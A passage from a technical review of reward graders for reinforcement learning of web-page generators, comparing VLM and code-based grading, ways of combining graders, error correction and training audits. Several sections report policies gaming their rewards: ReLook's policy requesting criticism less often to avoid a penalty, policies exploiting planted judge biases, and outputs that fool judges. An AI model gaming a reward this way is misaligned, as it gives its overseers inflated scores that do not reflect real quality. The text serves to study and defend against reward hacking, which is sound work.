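When trained with the visual reward alone, Qwen produced pages that looked better but passed slightly fewer tests. The drop may be due to chance, because the paper gives no margin of error and Llama improved on both measures. Even so, the visual score alone would not have revealed the drop.

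### Ranking pages instead of scoring them

The researchers behind *UI2Code^N* found that a VLM's absolute scores were noisy and poorly calibrated, so they based the reward on comparisons. Their policy, a model with 9 billion parameters, writes 16 copies of a screenshot. A VLM then compares every pair of copies that render:

reward = 1 + number of wins + ½ × number of ties

A copy that fails to render gets −1. When the task is to polish an existing page, a version worse than the previous one gets 0.

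Suppose the policy writes four copies of the pricing page, which would get absolute scores of 20, 80, 81 and 82. If the comparisons put them in the same order, their ranking rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. GRPO turns the two sets of rewards into these advantages:

| Absolute score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.73 | −1.34 |
| 80 | +0.54 | −0.45 |
| 81 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
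| 82 | +0.62 | +1.34 |

With absolute scores, training mostly discourages the bad copy and treats the other three almost alike. With ranking, it also separates the good copies from each other and even discourages the one that scored 80. That helps if the copy that scored 82 really is better, but if the differences are noise, the policy learns from them anyway.

Ranking therefore needs a grader that can tell similar pages apart. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5V agreed with people on only 62% of 100 comparisons. Fine-tuning it on about 8,500 comparisons labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised agreement to 94%. GPT-5 reached 85% on the same 100 comparisons.

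Even with a better grader, the signal probably weakens as pages improve. A polishing step raised the score 74.5% of the time when a page started below 80, but only 53.1% of the time when it started at 80 or more. The researchers think many of the later changes are stylistic. If so, ranking those pages would reward differences that hardly matter.

The researchers trained the same starting model with different rewards. In screenshot copying, absolute VLM scores improved the model moderately, and ranking improved it more. CLIP similarity made it worse than before reinforcement learning. In the polishing task, absolute scores helped a little on synthetic pages but did not consistently help on real ones, while ranking helped on both.

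CLIP's failure as a reward is consistent with its weakness at detecting missing content. A VLM also graded the test, which gives VLM-trained policies an advantage, but that wouldn't easily explain why the CLIP-trained policy scored below its starting point. The result doesn't show that hand-written rewards are worse in general, because the experiment didn't try Design2Code's Position or Block-Match scores as rewards, and both predicted human preferences better than CLIP did.

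Some of the advantage of ranking over absolute scores may also come from using a better grader. The paper describes using ordinary GLM-4.5V to assign the absolute scores and the fine-tuned version to judge the comparisons.

Grading 16 copies can take 120 comparisons, but these run in parallel and accounted for only 2.2% of the training time. Writing the pages took 75.4% and rendering them took 22.4%. These percentages measure time and don't show how much hardware each step used. In ReLook, the grader, which also writes criticism for the policy, used 32 of the 64 graphics processors.

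### Who graded the results

A policy can learn to get higher scores from one grader without producing better pages. The final test is therefore more convincing if it uses a different grader, and even more so if it uses different evidence.

| System | Grader behind the reward | Grader in the main test | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesCoder (Xiao and colleagues) | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | The same two graders | A benchmark for charts |
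| ReLook (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unit tests, human comparison |
| *UI2Code^N*, copying | GLM-4.5V, fine-tuned | o4-mini | Three other VLMs, similarity formulas |
| *UI2Code^N*, polishing | GLM-4.5V, fine-tuned on Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro | |
| WebUIProof (Tsai and colleagues) | A VLM and an agent that proposes its own tests | An agent with fixed tests | Human labels for 100 samples per model |

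AesCoder has the least independent test. Xiao and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 page designs. But the benchmark uses the same screenshot and interaction graders as the reward. Only AesCoder was trained on those graders' scores, so some of its lead may come from learning what they score highly. AesCoder also improved on PandasPlotBench, which tests charts, but that gain combines the effects of reinforcement learning and training on example code.

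To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues used different models as graders for training and testing. But both models receive screenshots taken at the same three moments and apply similar criteria, so both are likely to miss a fault that appears only after a click.

They therefore also had five people run two pages for each of 100 tasks, one by the full ReLook system and one by the original Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, ReLook's page was better in 50 cases, equal in 30 and worse in 20. If training had made no difference, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in a thousand trials. Because the people could try the controls, this is the strongest evidence that ReLook produces better pages. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the visual reward and how much from learning to revise.

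The copying results in *UI2Code^N* are useful because four VLMs graded the policy before and after reinforcement learning:

| Test grader | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 79.3 | 88.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.4 | 84.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 | 82.2 | 9.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 84.7 | 91.1 | 6.4 |

GLM-4.5V's scores rose less than those of the other three VLMs, whereas they should have risen more if the policy had learned to exploit that model's quirks. They also had the least room to rise, but as a share of the remaining points, their gain (42%) lies between those of the others (35% to 45%). Scores from the three hand-written formulas improved too. Block-Match rose from 86.8 to 88.7, Position from 81.7 to 83.8 and Colour from 69.7 to 72.6. One exploit is unlikely to have raised the scores from all four VLMs and all three formulas, so the copies probably do look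 more like their references. None of these measures covers how the copies behave.

There is less independent evidence for polishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the comparisons that trained the reward's grader, then graded the final test. Any preference of Gemini's that people don't share could have passed through the grader to the policy and raised its test score. In a separate study of page editing, though, people rated the policy's work 4.60 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 4.87 after.

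Tsai and colleagues checked whether the test grader still agrees with people on pages from the trained model. It agreed in 85 of 100 cases for the trained Qwen model, compared with 86 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so training didn't noticeably reduce agreement. The grader and the people reached opposite verdicts (full completion versus none) in 5 cases for the trained model, 1 for Claude and 3 for Gemini, which are too few to reveal a trend. The check covers only the test grader, not the scores used as the training reward.

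Jiang and colleagues report that with WebGen-R1, the share of sites that render rose from 30.6% to 95.9%, and their measure of functional quality rose from 1.6% to 29.2%. The gain in functional quality is large for such a small model, but functional quality still lags far behind rendering. The reward would do little to close that gap, because a site that loads without errors already gets the full score for function.

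### Which defences against reward hacking were tested

During training, the policy in ReLook can request criticism from the grader and then revise its page. Some revisions made the page worse, so Li and colleagues added a penalty for those. They found that the policy exploited this rule by requesting criticism less often, which avoided the penalty without improving its revisions.

A new rule replaced the penalty and keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the best so far. The policy gets up to ten tries, and if none succeeds, it stops revising and keeps the earlier page. Under this rule, the policy revised more often during training, so the rule fixed the observed hack.

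The rule guarantees only that the scores rise, although Li and colleagues say it guarantees steady improvement. If every revision is exactly as good as the original and the grader's scores vary at random, the original has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest among the eleven pages, so the rule accepts a revision that is no better 91% of the time. Real graders also give tied scores, which lowers this figure somewhat. The rule doesn't require a minimum margin or a second opinion, either of which would make such mistakes rarer.

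ReLook's best-known safeguard is giving zero reward to pages that fail to render. During training, the share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80%. The researchers credit both this rule and a prompt instruction to write code that a browser can run, without separating their effects. The rule seems useful, since adding it raised the visual score from 24.9 to 25.8. The paper asserts that the rule prevents reward hacking, but it doesn't show a policy earning high scores for broken pages without the rule. The rule also gives zero to a sound page that loads too slowly for the screenshots.

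*UI2Code^N* checked whether its policy learned to match screenshots by pinning every element to fixed coordinates. A page built this way would look right in a window of the original size, but content such as price cards might run off the edge of a phone screen. The share of elements with absolute positioning, the CSS setting that pins them in place, fell from 0.7% to 0.5% during reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the policy didn't use this shortcut. It could still have used others, such as fixed widths that break on a small screen.

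Other defences remain untested. The WebUIProof reward includes a code score partly to discourage pages that look acceptable but do very little. But a policy could earn points for event handling by writing handlers that do nothing useful, and the paper doesn't report a search for such code. Jiang and colleagues write that their template and static checks strongly guarantee functionality, but the checks cover files, commands and the form of the code, all of which can be correct on a site whose controls do nothing. Xiao and colleagues call their combination of graders reliable and robust. Combining graders does make it harder to score well on appearance alone, but a policy can still exploit a fault that the graders share.

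The short training runs are another reason for caution. ReLook trained for at most 40 steps, WebUIProof for 100 and *UI2Code^N* for 400. In the mathematics experiment by Huang and colleagues, the fine-tuned grader seemed sound for about 450 iterations before the policy learned to exploit it. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, and a larger policy might find an exploit sooner, so the lack of a collapse in the three page-generation runs is weak evidence that their rewards would remain reliable under longer training.

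## Combining, correcting and auditing graders

None of the page-generation experiments ran long enough to show that its grader would stay reliable, so a developer planning a longer run has to add safeguards beforehand. The developer can start when deciding which parts of the page to check with code and which with a model.

### A composite grader for the pricing page

A composite grader gives each item to code or to a model, whichever handles it better. It also has a few hard conditions, which a page must meet to get any score at all. For the pricing page, it could have nine items:

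| Item | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The page loads and shows three priced plans (hard condition) | Browser measurements | Code |
| 2. Yearly billing shows ten times each monthly price, and monthly billing restores the original prices (hard condition) | Prices before and after each click | A model operates the control, code checks the prices |
| 3. Item 2 still holds after the price list changes (hard condition) | The same test with random prices | As for item 2 |
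| 4. The three cards form a row with aligned tops | Element positions | Code |
| 5. Nothing overflows on a phone | Page width at 390 pixels | Code |
| 6. The highlight has the reference's blue | Colours in both screenshots | Code |
| 7. The middle card stands out | Screenshot | VLM |
| 8. Fonts and spacing resemble the reference | Both screenshots | VLM |
| 9. The feature lists are easy to read | Screenshot | VLM |

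In item 2, the model finds the control, so a page that says "Annual" or has two buttons can pass. Code then reads the prices, treats "$100.00" and "$100" as the same number, and compares the prices with the expected values. Because the model gives no verdict on the switch, it can't misread an unchanged $10 as $100 or, as Anthropic's evaluator did, dismiss a fault it has found.

Item 3 catches hard-coded prices. The grader should draw new prices each time, because a policy could learn the right answers for two or three fixed lists. The request also has to specify where the price list goes, or the grader can't change it.

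The score is 0 if any hard condition fails. Otherwise, it is the average of items 4 to 9. A copy that matches the screenshot exactly but has a switch that doesn't work gets 0, even though it averages 100 on items 4 to 9. A working page might get 0 for misaligned cards, 67 for its spacing and 100 on the other four items, which gives it a score of 78.

Like RefCraft's minimum rule, hard conditions magnify the grader's mistakes. The grader in *EvoWeb* gave less than a full pass to 4% of the tests that deserved one. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, items 2 and 3 would together give a score of 0 to about 8% of perfect pages. Ten such conditions would give 0 to about a third of them, so it is best to use few hard conditions.

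Hard conditions can also leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from. If 5% of its pages meet all three, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no such page, and every page in those groups gets 0. One solution is to give a failing page 10 points for each hard condition it meets, and a passing page 50 points plus half its average on the other items. A page's appearance still can't make up for a broken switch, but a page that loads now scores higher than one that doesn't.

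Sometimes the agent won't find the switch. The grader should then record the item as unresolved rather than broken. In a benchmark, a person can try the switch. In training, a second attempt is worthwhile, but a page that is still unresolved should probably get 0. If training skipped those pages, a policy could avoid penalties by writing controls that the agent can't find.

The composite grader prevents errors in reading exact values and stops a good appearance from offsetting a broken function. It doesn't improve the VLM's judgment on items 7 to 9, and it misses any fault that no item covers, such as a wrong total at checkout.

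### Accepting a page if either grader does, or only if both do

A developer can also have two graders judge the same item. Li and colleagues tried this in WebDevJudge because their code readers accepted too many broken controls and their interactive grader, UI-TARS-1.5, rejected too many working ones. They kept the code reader's verdicts on the purpose of the page and its visible elements. For items about behaviour, they used an "or" rule, which accepts an item if either grader does.

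Agreement with the experts rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 as the code reader and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3. Each gain amounts to eight or nine of the 654 pairs and could be due to chance. Both combinations used the same interactive grader on the same pairs, so the second result only weakly confirms the first. The paper describes the interactive grader as a precise filter, but under an "or" rule it can't filter out anything the code reader accepts.

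An "or" rule removes false rejections because a working switch fails only if both graders reject it. It adds false acceptances because a dead switch passes if either grader accepts it. An "and" rule, which requires both graders to accept, does the reverse. If the graders err independently, with false positive rates a and b and false negative rates c and d, the combined rates are:

| Rule | False positive rate | False negative rate |
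|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | c × d |
| "And" | a × b | 1 − (1 − c)(1 − d) |

The error rates from Li and colleagues' 502 small cases show how large the effect could be:

| Grader | False positive rate | False negative rate | Mistakes if 10 of 100 switches work | Mistakes if 90 of 100 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 44% | 10% | 40 | 13 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, in the browser | 19% | 30% | 20 | 29 |
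| Either accepts ("or") | 54% | 3% | 49 | 8 |
| Both accept ("and") | 8% | 37% | 11 | 34 |

Real graders share some of their mistakes, so the combined rates would probably change less than this, but in the same directions.

For evaluation, the "or" rule suits strong page generators. Most of their controls work, so a rejection often means that the grader failed to operate the page. However, the rule favours any model that writes convincing code for controls that don't work. If people are available, they can settle the graders' disagreements instead. If 90 of 100 switches worked, the two graders would disagree on about 35, and after people had settled those, only three or four verdicts would still be wrong.

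For training, the "and" rule is usually safer. Suppose 10% of the policy's pages have a working switch. Then 46% of rewarded pages work under the "and" rule, compared with 17% under the "or" rule. However, the "and" rule gives a weaker signal, because at least one working page earns a reward in only 41% of groups of eight, compared with 56% under the "or" rule.

The code reader's false positives are probably exploitable. Under an "or" rule, the policy can earn the reward by writing plausible click-handling code that GPT-4.1 accepts, even if the switch fails every time UI-TARS-1.5 clicks it, whereas under an "and" rule a broken page has to mislead both graders. If errors were random instead, the "or" rule would become the better reward once most pages worked, because it would rarely penalise a good page.

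The "and" rule doesn't catch a fault that both graders miss. It also keeps every false rejection by either grader, so a hand-written script should test controls that the interactive grader can't operate, such as sliders. Running the same grader again is a poor substitute for adding a second one. When Wang and colleagues ran RefCraft's judge three times on the same inputs, its scores correlated at up to 0.92, so most of its mistakes probably recur.

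There is little evidence that more elaborate ways of combining judges work as training rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe one study whose method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and another in which aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

### Re-examining rejections

A second grader takes extra compute, but it doesn't have to judge every output. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker first compares each answer with the known one. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, so TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks a random tenth of the rejected answers.

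The results of the appeals give an estimate of the checker's false negative rate:

missed right answers = successful appeals / share of rejections sent to appeal

false negative rate = missed right answers / (missed right answers + accepted answers)

Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and rejects 700. TinyV re-examines 10% of the rejections, or 70 answers, and overturns 7. That suggests the checker wrongly rejected about 7 / 0.1 = 70 correct answers, for a false negative rate of 70 / (300 + 70) = 19%. The training program updates a running average of this rate at every step, so the estimate can follow the policy as it changes.

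The program then uses the estimate to set the size of each push on the policy. An accepted answer gets a weight equal to the false negative rate, here +0.19, and a rejected answer gets that rate minus 1, here −0.81. On average, a right answer gets

0.81 × 0.19 + 0.19 × (−0.81) = 0

because the checker accepts 81% of right answers and rejects 19%. A wrong answer that the checker always rejects gets −0.81. Training therefore moves probability away from wrong answers, and the positive and negative pushes on right answers cancel out.

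Cai and colleagues call this forward correction. Their other method, backward correction, needs both error rates and adjusts the reward itself:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The divisor is 1 minus the two error rates, so when those rates are high, it is small and the corrected rewards vary widely.

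GRPO normally subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel either correction. The advantages are the same whether the two possible rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore put their corrected values directly into the update.

The table shows the average share of problems that four models solved on the first attempt, across six mathematics benchmarks:

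| Model | Before training | Rule alone | Model judge alone | Rule with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat the rule alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The gains were less consistent when a model got eight attempts at each problem, and two of the four models did slightly worse with the full method than with the rule alone. Using a model as the only judge gave the worst result of the four training methods for every model, and left Llama worse than before training.

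Appeals without the correction beat the rule for only one model, possibly because sampling a tenth of the rejections recovers few correct answers, while TinyV mistakenly accepts some wrong ones. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the researchers consulted TinyV whenever the rule rejected an answer. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rate. The forward weights of +0.19 and −0.81 are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 with 0.81 subtracted from both. In theory, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the update, and random errors only shrink the signal, so the uncorrected update already has the right average direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the first point but argue that the constant still matters in practice because of clipping (a limit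 on how far one update can move the policy) and small batches. Their method also leaves out the group normalisation, which could explain part of the gain.

The estimate also depends on TinyV's accuracy. On one model, TinyV overturned 27% of the rejections it examined, but may have been wrong about some of them. In the earlier example, if it also accepted a tenth of the 630 wrong answers the checker had rejected, the estimated false negative rate would be 31% instead of 19%. This error may do little harm, because forward correction gave similar results in a separate test when the assumed rate was 10 points too high or too low.

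For the pricing page, the first grader could be a lightweight browser script, with an interactive grader to re-examine its rejections. An appeal would rescue a working page whose switch has the id "plan-toggle". However, the scheme relies on the first grader's acceptances being almost all right, which isn't true of browser scripts. In *FrontendBench*, they accepted about one faulty page in six, and appeals wouldn't catch those errors because only rejected pages are re-examined. Sending every rejection to appeal is in effect an "or" rule. A developer who is more worried about false acceptances should use the second grader on accepted pages, which is in effect an "and" rule.

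### Why correcting an average rate doesn't stop an exploit

Return to the policy whose 100 pricing pages include 20 with a working switch, 8 with one that only slides, and 72 with a dead one. The grader accepts the 28 pages whose switch works or slides, which gives it a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 0. Backward correction gives these rewards:

| Pages | Reward before correction | Reward after correction |
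|---|---|---|
| 20 with a working switch | 1 | 1 |
| 8 with a false switch | 1 | 1 |
| 72 with a dead switch | 0 | −0.11 |

The correction works on average. The 80 faulty pages get a total of 8 × 1 − 72 × 0.11 ≈ 0, as they would from a perfect grader. But a page with a false switch still gets as much as one that works, and no formula that uses only the verdict can separate them, because both pages get the same verdict.

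Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on the covariance between the grader's verdicts and the features that the policy adjusts, among outputs that are equally correct. The covariance is zero if the grader accepts faulty pages at random, but if it accepts the ones with an animated switch, the covariance is nonzero and training produces more animated switches. When the covariance is nonzero, they recommend making the grader itself harder to fool.

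They did test one kind of systematic error, in which the checker wrongly rejected 5% of answers in some formats and 45% in others, and the corrections still helped. But Gupta and Joshi point out that neither this method nor a similar one has a test against false positives that the policy can exploit. In another experiment, where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

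### Auditing the grader during training

To find an exploit, people have to look at the pages the policy is producing. In an audit, they label a random sample of those pages without seeing the grader's verdicts, and they should use each page themselves instead of judging from the grader's screenshots.

Suppose people reject 200 of the pages in a sample, and the grader accepted 10 of those. The estimated false positive rate is 10 / 200 = 5%. A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty, which the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, can express:

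(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.05, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the estimate. The 200 pages are all faulty ones. If 70% of the policy's pages work, people have to label about 670 pages to find 200 faulty ones.

A low rate at one checkpoint also doesn't rule out a rare exploit. If 1 in 500 faulty pages contains a feature that always fools the grader, a sample of 200 will miss it 67% of the time. Training can make that feature common later, so the developer has to repeat the audit. This example shows how the results might change if people label 200 pages at each of four checkpoints:

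| Training step | Grader accepts | People accept | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 56 | 8 | 4 | 6% |
| 500 | 104 | 98 | 12 | 6 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 142 | 128 | 18 | 4 | 25% |
| 1,500 | 176 | 122 | 56 | 2 | 72% |

The gap between the reward and the human verdict grows from 2 percentage points to 3, 7 and finally 27. By step 1,000, the false positive rate has risen well beyond what chance would explain, from an interval of 3% to 11% at the start to one of 16% to 36%. The policy still seems to be improving at that point, because people accept more pages than before. By step 1,500, the number of good pages has fallen while the reward has kept rising. The audit should record both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, because the gap can also be small when there are many of the first and almost as many of the second.

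How often to audit depends on how quickly a policy finds exploits. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in model judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. With an audit every 500 steps, all six exploits would have begun before the first audit. In another case, a policy trained on its own majority answers to mathematics problems, and the accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

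A stronger model can do some of the checking between human audits. In the experiment with planted biases, an auditing agent flagged all six runs where the policy had exploited a bias. But a policy can also learn to fool the stronger model. When researchers trained policies with reasoning models as judges, the outputs fooled both those judges and the separate judge meant to measure true quality.

When an audit finds an exploit, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint and repair the grader. For a false switch, the repaired grader should check the prices after a click. But a repair may cover only the exploits the developer already knows about. In one mathematics experiment, researchers fine-tuned judges on short texts that had fooled them. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42. False positives had caused eight runs to collapse with the original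 judges, and none of these collapsed with the hardened ones. But a new search found other texts that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Occasional correct rewards aren't enough to prevent training from collapsing. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using the exact checker every tenth step only delayed runs that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse took an exact check every second step. For web pages, the closest equivalent to an exact checker is a person, so checking that often would be too expensive.

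### What to report about a grader

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because studies rarely describe their graders in enough detail to compare results. Its recommendations, with their technical terms explained, are:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Its identity, version and settings; which outputs it can handle; whether it judges items or whole outputs; its output limit; separately, the grader for the final test |
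| Grader's errors | How often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects (or J, with its margin of error), measured early and late in training on what the policy itself produces; whether the errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks; how often the grader gives no valid verdict |
| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; the final and best checkpoints; success in one attempt and in several; variation between repeated runs; no reliance on the variety of outputs as a sign of health |
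| Final test | More than one family of models; comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; test material newer than the model, and a check for leaked answers; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward is right, as well as how often the substitute answer is right |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; example solutions filtered by true quality if the policy learned from another model's work; published verdicts and code |

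The protocol was written mainly for mathematics and code. For web pages, the grader's settings should also include the browser version, fonts, window sizes and waiting times. In the example above, measuring errors only at the start and end would show that something went wrong, but not that the grader was already failing at step 1,000.

Among the page-generation studies, Tsai and colleagues came closest to following the recommendation on errors, but they checked only their test grader, not the scores they used as the reward.
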